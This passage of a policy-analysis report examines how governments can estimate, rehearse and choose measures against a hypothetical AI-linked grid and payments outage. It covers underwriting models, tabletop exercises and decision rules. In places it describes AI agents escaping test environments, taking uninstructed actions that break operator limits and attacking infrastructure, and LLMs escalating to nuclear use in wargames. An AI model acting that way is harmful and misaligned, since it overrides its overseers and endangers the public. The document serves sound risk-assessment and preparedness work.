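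They also doubted that more detail helps when data is scarce, since it can make a guess look precise. They could not agree on how to combine benchmark scores, incident reports and expert opinion, all of which have faults. Companies may report successes more readily than failures, and incident records often do not say whether the attackers used AI. SaferAI's method uses a world without AI as its baseline, which will also become harder to observe as attackers adopt AI everywhere.

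The hardest question is how to tell whether a model is good. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes to check against, and the purpose of the work is to prevent them. The workshop's partial answers include testing single steps with randomised trials and checking how much the result changes when an input changes. In the outage scenario, halving the chance of an attack by straying agents lowers the total by only about 16 per cent, while halving the chance of a slow recovery halves the total, so an error about the agents would distort the estimate less. Checks like this can show that a model depends on its weakest input, but they cannot show that the model matches reality.

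### One body writes the story and another prices it

Carpenter and colleagues propose an institutional process, called dark speculation, to counter the persuasive effect of a good story. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The agency then adds the result to its running estimate, publishes both, and writes the next story.

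Their precedent is the request that American insurers received about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Its instructions are precise enough for insurers to estimate the cost. For example, insurers must assume that every employee in the affected area makes a claim for medical expenses. But the request leaves out the probability of the attack, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

The mathematics comes from insurance. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and *Z*ᵢ the loss from each one. The total loss is

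*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(t)

In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at random at an average rate λ, and each costs ξ on average with a variance of σ². The expected loss per period is then λξ and its variance is λ(σ² + ξ²). For the outage, with a five-year probability of 0.0087 and an average cost of €20 billion, the expected loss is €174 million. If the cost has a standard deviation of €10 billion, the total loss has a standard deviation of about €2.1 billion, or 12 times the expected loss. A ministry that set aside €174 million per period would almost never need the money, but it would have far too little if an outage occurred.

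Carpenter and colleagues multiply the estimated rate by the estimated cost for each type of event that has happened or that somebody has imagined, then add up the results. They call the total the process-knowable risk estimate because it leaves out events nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who does no organised speculation notices an imagined danger only with probability π, and therefore misses an average of (1 − π)λξ of its expected loss. If π were 0.3 for the outage, the analyst would miss about €122 million.

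This result is less impressive than it looks because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth. If underwriters consistently overrate AI dangers, an analyst who ignores them could come closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues do consider overanxious estimates, and show that one frightening story could push the total past the threshold at which a regulator would ban a technology. Their remedy is to separate the underwriters from the body that writes the stories, so that the underwriters have no stake in a story and can give it a rate close to zero.

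The argument for separation assumes that underwriters get better at spotting exaggeration as it grows. That is plausible for people who price disasters for a living, but nobody has tested it on AI scenarios. Underwriters may also defer to the specialists who wrote the scenario, especially if it involves software they don't understand. The outage panel's separate judges could defer in the same way, which is one reason to choose them from the same fields as the writers.

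The simple version of the model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may show others how to repeat it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that analysts could adapt the mathematics. They also suggest keeping some scenarios private, because criminals could learn from a published story and a misaligned AI system might choose a plan that it knew people had not imagined.

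### The case for giving no number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates for the most extreme risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer counts similar past cases. A physicist can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory. Forecasters who have neither past cases nor a tested theory can only report their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give no weight to such estimates of the chance of human extinction.

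Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can learn from experience which forecasters are good at estimating the chance of very rare events. Scoring rules reward accuracy over many questions, and a forecaster who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million loses almost no points. They also argue that governments must justify restrictions on citizens with reasons that reasonable people can accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They accept some forecasting about AI, and think that forecasts of benchmark results or economic effects are more achievable and meaningful.

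One reply is that a government makes a judgement even if it refuses to state it, because a government that spends nothing on a danger is in practice treating it as small. Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a number for a one-off event is a clear way to say how strongly somebody believes it will happen. Words are often less clear than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

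Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing figures they do not yet trust, because a critic can then point to the one they disagree with. This is a good reason to use numbers inside a panel, where everyone can see how weak they are, but not in a speech, because people will soon repeat them without the warnings.

The replies do not answer the complaint about evidence. Nobody has shown that people who forecast ordinary events well can also forecast extinction, and stating a belief precisely does not supply evidence for it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's test can give different results for different parts of a scenario. The panel can put a number on how long a restart takes, because engineers have past cases and a good theory. It can defend a rough estimate of the likelihood of criminal attacks on power companies, because police have records of them. It can decline to estimate the likelihood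 that straying agents attack a grid, because it has only one loosely related incident and no theory of why they would do it.

### A number, a range, a band or nothing

The table applies this reasoning to the outage. A band here is one of the broad likelihood classes in a scheme such as the British register, which has five classes ranging from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent.

| What to report | When | Example from the outage |
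|---|---|---|
| A number | There are enough similar cases, or a tested theory, and conditions have not changed much | The chance that a power station's emergency generator fails to start |
| A range | Experts agree on how the system works but not on a quantity | The chance that recovery takes over a week once attackers are in the control systems |
| A band | Several uncertain steps combine, and only the order of magnitude means anything | The chance that criminals cause the outage within five years |
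| Nothing | Experts disagree about whether or how the event could happen, or no evidence favours one band over another | The chance that straying agents cause the outage |

A band has to hold under reasonable changes to the model. The three estimates of 0.29, 0.87 and 0.76 per cent all fall between 0.2 and 1 per cent, but allowing for both dependence and model error gives about 1.3 per cent, in the next band up. The panel should name both bands if a change that nobody can rule out moves the result across one boundary, and give no band if it moves the result across three or four.

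Slow catastrophes usually belong in the last row too. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. A gradual loss of human influence also has no attempts or successes to count.

If the panel gives no probability for the straying agents, it can still describe the pathway, identify which steps have evidence behind them, and say what discovery would justify an estimate. It should also keep the entry on the minister's list, since people can easily treat a missing estimate as a probability of zero.

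Any figure shared outside the group should come with its time horizon, the date, the assumptions about dependence and the names of those who disagree. For the outage, the minister would receive two bands for the criminal version, covering 0.2 to 5 per cent over five years, and no band for the version involving agents. A note beneath the bands would record that one expert still puts the likelihood of the outage as a whole at one in 20, while another puts it at one in 5,000.

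## Rehearsing scenarios in tabletop exercises and games

A tabletop exercise brings together people who would have to make decisions in a crisis, such as whether to order a cloud company to shut down its machines. They hear how the crisis begins and say what they would do as a facilitator gives them more news. Nobody on the panel that wrote and judged the outage scenarios would have to give such an order, and nobody has checked who could.

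In a tabletop exercise, a particular person has to declare an emergency, and the other players can ask on what evidence and under which law. A written scenario can skip these details and simply state that "the government declares an emergency". Players also know only what they would know at the time. For example, in a blackout scenario, a control-room engineer sees only that the switches have stopped responding, while a reader knows from the first page that AI agents caused the blackout.

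Exercises are also good at exposing conflicts between plans. Suppose a hospital, a telephone company and a data centre each have a sound plan for the first day without power, but each plan relies on the same fuel company delivering to them first. Someone reading the plans separately could easily miss this, but in an exercise the three managers would discover it as soon as they all called the fuel company.

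### Designing an exercise

The design of an exercise should follow from the question it is meant to answer. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Howard Foard, who runs wargaming at the consultancy Booz Allen, wants clients to name the weakness they hope to test. Another practitioner, Brian Donohue, warns that groups without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". For the outage, a usable aim would be to find out whether anybody can legally order the cloud shutdown and how long it takes. Raising awareness of AI risk is a less useful aim because almost any exercise would achieve it.

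*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes three common sizes of exercise. A decision game takes an hour or two and usually consists of a prompt and some questions. A tabletop exercise takes longer, and the players' choices can change what happens next. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to prepare.

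People who play their own jobs in an exercise can reveal how their organisation would behave. A law student playing a minister can help test whether a scenario makes sense, but does not know whether the minister's office has the grid operator's night-time phone number. Participants can also swap roles. For example, a regulator who plays an AI company may see why the company would delay reporting an AI's escape.

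Designers call each piece of news that players receive at a set time during an exercise an inject. Injects can be late, incomplete or wrong, as news would be in a crisis, and they can make something the plan depends on unavailable. For example, one consultant in Hurley's article tells players that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. If there are too many such problems, players are certain to fail and learn little from it.

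**Judging moves.** If the grid engineer decides to restart one region by hand, somebody has to decide whether it works. Under free judging, an expert decides on the spot, which lets players try anything but makes the result depend on the expert. Under fixed rules, the engineer might roll a die with a 60 per cent chance of success. Fixed rules treat every group alike but handle actions the designers did not foresee badly. A matrix game is a compromise in which players argue for and against a move before an umpire sets the odds. In larger games, a separate team called the white cell judges the moves.

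Controllers have a lot of power over the outcome of an exercise. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank 16 simulated warships in a surprise attack. The controllers restored the ships and later restricted his moves. Restarting was reasonable because thousands of troops were waiting to test other things, but the eventual American victory was poor evidence that the fleet could survive.

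**Recording and debriefing.** Observers need a common form, or each will write down whatever seemed dramatic. Afterwards, the players compare what they believed at each point and decide what to change. Debriefing has the best experimental support of any part of an exercise. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled results from 46 samples and found that it improved performance by about 25 per cent over control groups, although most of the tasks were more routine than a national blackout.

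### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The most thoroughly described AI game is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies competing to build "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among possible advances. Teams commit to their moves before seeing one another's, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then determines the results from each team's budget, its scores for soft, military and cyber power, and dice rolls.

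Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance. A co-author who had not run any games asked the facilitators to write down their conclusions separately, then helped them group the answers.

Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and victims often discovered it only near the end, when they could no longer catch up. Companies told governments that safety mattered while neglecting it internally. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led the team playing China to seize Taiwan's chip factories. Good endings nearly always required rivals to cooperate, which they found difficult.

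No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew the arguments for caution. This suggests that concern about safety may not be enough to prevent deployment when people think a rival is about to win. But the rules also encouraged racing, because the game has victory conditions that a team could miss by waiting, and gambling with human survival risked only a bad ending to the game. Some teams paused development earlier, which often led to better outcomes, so the games do not show that a pause is impossible.

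The count also does not measure how often real companies would delay. If the 43 games were independent samples, seeing no delays would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent among similar players under the same rules, since 0.93⁴³ is roughly 0.05. But the games were not independent, because the same three people ran them and exchanged lessons.

Those three people had also helped design the game, judged its moves and co-written the study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose this, and that players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. The facilitators completed record forms for only 17 of the games. They became more worried about an AI race leading to war as they ran more games, which may reflect real insight or repeated exposure to a story they had helped to write.

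The designers set AI progress in the game at a faster pace than they expected in reality, partly to surprise players, and that pace turned out to be more accurate than their own estimates. They had not intended it as a forecast, and its accuracy is not evidence about how governments would respond to that progress.

### RAND's crises after AGI

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the American president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The exercises run on a platform called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is meant to be both an immediate crisis and a sign that the world is moving towards transformative AI. Rich Girven of RAND compares the exercises to the feedback that any control system needs,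 because they let officials see their mistakes before a crisis.

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations, but its published reports cover smaller sets. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten, in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic that followed the accidental release of a virus AI had helped to create.

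RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an online campaign that exploits Americans' anger about job losses and unsafe AI, and the crisis escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Dedicated note-takers used a standard template, and the researchers then looked for themes that recurred across the games.

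Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They also thought that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. The outage could easily produce the same difficulties, since police who see a crowd outside a bank would have no way of knowing whether agents, criminals or an ordinary fault stopped the payments.

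Another listed finding is that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This may be true, but no members of the public took part, and the designers had written the campaign to work, so the players could only give opinions about why it did. The difficulty over responsibility is better supported because the players experienced it themselves, although the exercise lasted only two hours and the players were former officials, who lack the staff and intelligence reports that serving officials have.

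RAND recommends written playbooks, faster ways to identify attackers and clearer leadership between federal and state agencies. These ideas are sensible to investigate, but before paying for them, a government would need to check whether the gap exists in its own agencies or only among the exercise participants.

### Governments begin to practise

The US federal government held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024. According to HSToday, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies to a Microsoft building in Virginia for four hours. They worked through an incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information. The exercise led to a guide to cooperation between companies and government, which CISA published in January 2025 after a second exercise.

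In that exercise, the AI system was under attack. The Hugging Face incident and others in 2026 created a need to practise for attacks by AI systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance that CISA and two other American agencies issued on 16 October 2026. The guidance recommends drills and defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that break their operator's limits. If an outsider tricks an agent into attacking, its actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition. An exercise could test whether staff waste the first hour arguing about which of the two kinds of event they are facing.

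Two other American exercises in 2026 assumed a foreign enemy. On 27 April, 14 senior cybersecurity executives spent half a day at the Pentagon working through a scenario in which an adversary's AI attacks Army networks faster than people can respond (described in the Army's own account, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, on EIN Presswire). The organisers asked them to identify existing AI tools that would help. Companies that sell such tools have a commercial interest in recommending them, although the general in charge of Army Cyber Command said that none of the 19 points he took away was a specific product.

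In July, members of two U.S. House committees played American officials in a game set during a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that CSIS hosted the game, in which hackers attacked ports, railways and airports. Members had to choose which networks to defend first and judge whether moving forces would deter China or make matters worse. A committee release on EIN Presswire adds that an AI agent trained on public documents about both countries' cyber strategies simulated the attacks. Reporters had to leave so that members could speak freely, which probably improved the discussion but leaves outsiders with little evidence of what anyone learned.

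Neither game rehearses a blackout caused by an American company's own agents, in which the government has to work with that company. Drills by finance ministries may come closer to rehearsing the payments half of the outage. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the G7's finance ministers have approved tabletop drills on frontier AI. The ministers and their central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October 2026. Officials have not announced a date for the drills, according to *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026).

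### The AI companies' private exercises

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe involving AI. According to NDTV's account of the report, *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the executives expect that such a catastrophe would be a cyberattack that cuts off services such as banking, internet access, power or water, and they have considered both agents escaping a test environment and people misusing available models. The running example therefore resembles what the companies reportedly fear.

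An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios on the record that the company conducts preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. The statement does not mention a political revolt or any other specific scenario. Anthropic declined to comment. The claim that many insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months comes from people Axios did not name. They may know about incidents that outsiders do not, but they might also be repeating one another's fears, and nobody can check their past forecasts without their names.

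The reported planning also seems to be mainly about politics. Axios described preparation for public anger and a race to educate members of Congress, who might then try to restrict AI, although Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares the planning with the Pentagon's war games and business continuity exercises. A company can rehearse the political response thoroughly without practising how to stop its agents or whom to call at the electricity company. OpenAI may well practise these things too, but its statement does not establish that it does.

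Security specialists disagree about how bad such an attack could be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that warning "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster*. The outage, at a hypothetical €20 billion in one country, is much smaller, so someone who agrees with Notch about the swarm could still rehearse the outage.

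The articles also describe a real case in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The case supports the idea that one person with such tools can break into a bank. But stealing customer data falls far short of stopping a country's payments, and even further short of cutting off its power.

### What games can teach

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) say that role-play has a good record in forecasting as well as in education. Green (2005) provides some experimental support for this. He had students role-play eight real conflicts, disguised so that the students would not recognise them. The role-plays reached the actual decision about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for people who predicted the outcome without role-playing and 28 per cent for guessing.

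This is a reason to use role-play to study how known parties might behave in a dispute. But Green's players chose from a short list of possible decisions, and nobody has such a list for an AI crisis. The conflicts had also already happened, so the experiment did not test whether role-play can show how likely a conflict is to begin. In an exercise, the designer decides that the crisis happens, so even if all ten groups lose the grid for a week, the minister learns something about the groups and the rules but nothing about the chance of an attack.

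A convincing game can change a forecast. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the AI 2027 story, according to its website. Games can reveal a move the writers had missed, such as a government taking over a company earlier than they expected. But if the same people design the games and write the forecast, agreement between the two is weak evidence for the forecast. Players may also later think an outcome is likely because they played through it. Avin, who helped create Intelligence Rising, says in his survey of methods that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, and that role-play depends heavily on the facilitator and the expertise available.

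There is less evidence on whether AI games teach lasting lessons. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought that players became more open to the possibility of rapid change and humbler about their own plans. They formed these impressions from conversations during and just after the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate project to test them with surveys and interviews. A better test for the outage would be to give half the teams an exercise and the other half the same time to study the written plan, then surprise both with a different outage three months later. Observers who did not know which teams had practised would time each team's decisions.

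Language models are a cheap way to run more games. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference, and the discussions it generated between players were unrealistically harmonious.

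Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better. Testing a draft exercise with a language model can already reveal that a stage has only one sensible move or that an inject gives away the answer. A model could also play the attackers, as in the House game. It is a poor substitute for the officials, because the exercise is mainly meant to find out what those particular officials know and are allowed to do.

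### A one-day exercise for the outage

This plan is invented. The minister plays in person, with the head of the national cyber team, a control-room engineer, a card network manager, a central bank official, a hospital manager, an AI company's security chief and a cloud company's lawyer. The players from the AI and cloud companies sit in separate rooms and have to take part by phone. A retired restart engineer and a specialist in attacking networks judge the moves.

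Each stage lasts an hour. A second group of players with the same jobs does the exercise on another day. The AI company's agents caused the blackout in one run and criminals caused it in the other, but the players start without knowing which. Everything else stays the same, so the organisers can look for decisions that depend on the cause. With only one group for each cause, they should treat any difference as a lead to follow up.

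| Time in the story | What players learn | Decision they must make | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 06:00 | The power fails in freezing weather and grid controls stop responding. In the agent version, the AI company has lost track of some agents, and only its own player knows | Should the banks disconnect from the card network as a precaution, and who can tell them to? | Who claims authority and under which law; when the AI company reports the missing agents, and to whom |
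| Tuesday, 20:00 | Engineers restart one region and lose it again. Suspicious programs are running on rented machines that also hold hospital records, and the cloud company wants a written order before it acts | Should the government order all the machines off, some of them, or none? | How long it takes to find a legal power; whether anyone asks what else the machines do; who objects |
| Thursday, 12:00 | The attack seems to have stopped, but engineers want three more days of checks. Several hospital generators are failing, and the card network's backup data centre depends on the last substation in the restart plan | Should engineers restart now, wait, or change the order of the restart? | Whose estimate the minister relies on; what anyone would accept as proof that the attack is over; whether the minister hears about the substation |

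Before the exercise, the organisers write down what would count as success. In the second stage, for example, someone with the legal power to order the shutdown must decide within 30 minutes whether to do it. In the third, the minister must hear about the substation before choosing. The facilitator can also add a problem in which the head of the cyber team cannot be reached and a deputy has to take over.

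Every message begins and ends with the word "exercise", and players can telephone only each other, so that no one mistakes the scenario for a real event. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes such a mistake. On 9 November 1979, American fighter aircraft took off because someone had mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the air-defence headquarters. Checks exposed the error in under six minutes. A leaked exercise message saying that the country's banks had lost their payment system could send people to cash machines about as quickly.

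The players then spend 90 minutes on the debrief. They first write down privately what they thought was happening at each stage, so that they don't just adopt the minister's account. If nobody ordered the shutdown in time, the observers' notes should show whether the players found no legal power to order it, did not know who held that power, or could not reach that person. A lawyer can check the next morning whether the power exists. If it does, the ministry may need only a better contact list, and the minister need not ask parliament for an emergency law.

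## Choosing preventive measures when the odds are disputed

The minister for national resilience has to set a budget while experts disagree about how likely the outage is. To choose a measure, the minister needs a decision rule, a method for comparing measures whose results depend on what happens.

Suppose the country belongs to a bloc of 500 million people whose governments decide together. In a moderate attack, the week-long outage hits two countries the size of the minister's. In the worst case, it hits the whole bloc at the same cost per head. The governments can choose to take no further measures, to prepare for a faster recovery, or to make electricity and payment companies suspend their AI agents so that attackers cannot hijack them. The losses below are invented figures, in billions of dollars over five years, and include the cost of the measure.

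| Measure | No attack | Moderate attack | Worst case | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 0 | 40 | 500 | 500 | 360 |
| Prepare recovery | 2 | 12 | 150 | 150 | 10 |
| Suspend AI agents | 30 | 32 | 140 | 140 | 30 |

### Four decision rules

Let *L*ᵢⱼ be the loss from measure *i* in future *j*, and *p*ⱼ the probability of that future.

- **Expected loss**: choose the measure with the smallest Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ, the average of its losses weighted by their probabilities.
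- **Maximin**: choose the measure whose largest loss is smallest, which gives the least bad worst outcome. The name comes from versions that count gains, where the chooser maximises the minimum.
- **Minimax regret**: choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between *L*ᵢⱼ and the smallest loss that any available measure would have given in the same future.
- **Robustness**: choose the measure that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. The governments have to define "acceptably" first, for example as a regret of no more than $20 billion.

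Only the first rule needs probabilities. Under maximin, the governments would suspend the agents, because a worst-case loss of $140 billion is smaller than one of $150 billion. Under minimax regret, they would prepare, because preparation is at most $10 billion worse than the best measure in any future. Preparation is also the only measure that meets the $20 billion standard in all three futures.

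Maximin gives a lot of weight to a small difference in one column. Suspension costs $10 billion less than preparation in the worst case but $28 billion more if no attack comes. If an adviser suggested that both sectors go back to cash and hand-operated switches, at a cost of $110 billion in every future, maximin would require this measure even if everyone thought an attack very unlikely.

The same suggestion exposes a weakness in minimax regret. The smallest possible loss in the worst case is now $110 billion, so preparation's largest regret rises to $40 billion while suspension's stays at $30 billion. The governments would therefore switch from preparation to suspension because of a measure they will not adopt. Anyone who uses this rule should check whether the choice changes when advisers add or remove an option.

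### When the exact odds hardly matter

To use expected loss, suppose the chance of a moderate attack is 5 per cent and the chance of the worst case is *p*. The expected losses in billions of dollars are then:

- do nothing more: 2 + 500*p*
- prepare recovery: 2.5 + 148*p*
- suspend AI agents: 30.1 + 110*p*

Preparation has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between about 0.14 and 73 per cent. The panel's range for the criminal outage, 0.2 to 5 per cent, is within those limits. That range is only a rough guide, because it was for one country and an attack on the whole bloc is presumably less likely, but the governments do not need a better figure to choose preparation.

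The estimate of one in 5,000 is outside the limits, and the expert who gave it would do nothing more. If that estimate is right, preparing wastes about $0.4 billion, whereas doing nothing costs about $17 billion more than preparing if the other expert's estimate of one in 20 is right. The first expert can therefore accept preparation as cheap insurance without changing their estimate.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators who know the range of possible outcomes but not the odds. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall. The method works only if the limits of the range are sound. In the bloc's case, they depend partly on the probability of the moderate attack. If that were zero instead of 5 per cent,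 preparation would be worthwhile only for a *p* above about 0.57 per cent, which is inside the disputed range.

### When the odds decide the choice

Now suppose the worst case is an attack in which AI agents running the grids and payment systems destroy equipment and records beyond repair. The attack would cost $5,000 billion, and preparing for recovery would not reduce the loss. Suspending the agents beforehand would prevent the attack, so suspension would still cost its usual $30 billion in that future. The other losses stay the same.

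Suspension now has an expected loss of $30.1 billion whatever *p* is, while preparation's is $(2.5 + 4,998*p*) billion. Suspension is therefore better than preparation when *p* is above about 0.55 per cent. Below roughly that point, doing nothing costs about $0.5 billion less than preparation, so preparation is no longer the best choice at any probability.

This threshold is inside the panel's range. Suspending the agents wastes about $13 billion if *p* is 0.3 per cent, and failing to suspend them costs about $122 billion if it is 3 per cent. The panel gave its range for attacks by criminals and declined to give one for attacks by straying agents, so the governments have no agreed figure for the probability that matters most.

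The odds matter most where the harm is irreversible and preparation does not reduce it. Before paying for more forecasts, the governments should find out whether both conditions hold. Banks can test whether they could rebuild their records from copies kept offline, and engineers can estimate how many large transformers they could replace in a year. If recovery is possible, the first table applies, and preparation is the best choice across nearly the whole range of odds.

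### The case for precaution

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) argues that maximin is particularly important in regulation when an outcome would be extremely bad and scientists cannot estimate its probability. The argument draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains that caution would give up, and could hardly accept the worst outcome.

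Stephen Gardiner (2006) used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle for environmental policy. He imagined a choice between option A, which leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose B. Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, which has much the same effect as limiting an assessment to the worst credible case.

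In the irreversible version of the attack, the governments meet the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful because $30 billion is a lot to give up. Sunstein points out that the argument is close to trivial when precautions cost almost nothing, since everyone would agree to them, and that real disputes are usually about expensive ones. In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he warns against eliminating a worst case if doing so would impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or possible "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own.

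The last of these is the most serious objection to suspending the agents. Banks may be using the same agents to detect intruders, and criminals with a downloaded model would ignore the suspension. If losing those defences raised the worst loss under suspension in the first table from $140 billion to $160 billion, preparation would be the maximin choice. If both suspension and continued use could lead to a catastrophe of unknown size, the rule gives no clear answer.

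In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson defends maximin for AI in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that governments should not restrict people on the basis of extinction estimates that reasonable people can reject. Tokson says that taking this principle seriously would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities.

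Tokson is right that not knowing the odds is no reason to do nothing, but his evidence that the danger is substantial is weaker. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, but in the 2023 survey of AI researchers the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. He supported California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. A government that applied maximin strictly would go much further, perhaps by banning the models. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweigh the harms it prevents, so his position is closer to a cautious weighing of costs and benefits than to maximin.

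### Fat tails

In most insurance calculations, very large losses are so rare that they add little to the expected total. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this may not hold for climate change. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they cannot rule out extreme warming. As potential losses grow, their probability may then fall too slowly to offset their size, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

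Suppose the chance of losing $500 billion is 1 per cent, and each doubling of the loss halves the probability. Each doubling then adds $5 billion to the expected loss, which has no limit. Weitzman's model also assumes that people would give up almost anything to avoid losing nearly everything they consume. It implies that society should be willing to pay an unlimited share of its income to reduce the danger.

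William Nordhaus (2011) replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and how much people value their last bit of consumption. Robert Pindyck (2011) pointed out that if the possible loss is limited, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. In the example above, the expected loss falls from infinite to about $55 billion if losses stop near $550 trillion, the price that Stix and colleagues put on human extinction.

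A society also cannot spend nearly all its income on preventing each of several catastrophes with fat tails. Weitzman's argument is still a good reason to keep the last rows of a loss table even though their probabilities are small. It helps less in deciding how much to spend on preventing those losses, since the answer depends mainly on the limit that somebody chooses.

### Robust decision making

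Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making at RAND for cases in which the parties cannot agree on a forecast. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with the measures under discussion and look for futures in which each would fail, using hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions. The work has five steps:

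1. The parties list their aims, the available measures, the uncertainties, and the relationships that connect a measure to its results.
2. Analysts calculate how each measure would perform in every future.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The parties compare what they would gain and lose by choosing each measure.
5. They design a new measure that deals with the failures, then go back to step 2.

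The bloc's governments could begin with six futures, pairing each of three values of *p* with either a recoverable or an irreversible worst case. The table gives each measure's regret, calculated here from expected losses in billions of dollars.

| Worst case | *p* | Do nothing more | Prepare recovery | Suspend AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 0.02% | 0 | 0.4 | 28.0 |
| Recoverable | 1% | 3.0 | 0 | 27.2 |
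| Recoverable | 5% | 17.1 | 0 | 25.7 |
| Irreversible | 0.02% | 0 | 0.5 | 27.1 |
| Irreversible | 1% | 21.9 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Irreversible | 5% | 221.9 | 222.3 | 0 |

Preparation is within $1 billion of the best measure in four futures. It fails badly in the other two, where the worst case is irreversible and has a probability of at least 1 per cent. In step 5, analysts would therefore look for a measure to add to preparation that protects against irreversible harm without the full cost of suspension.

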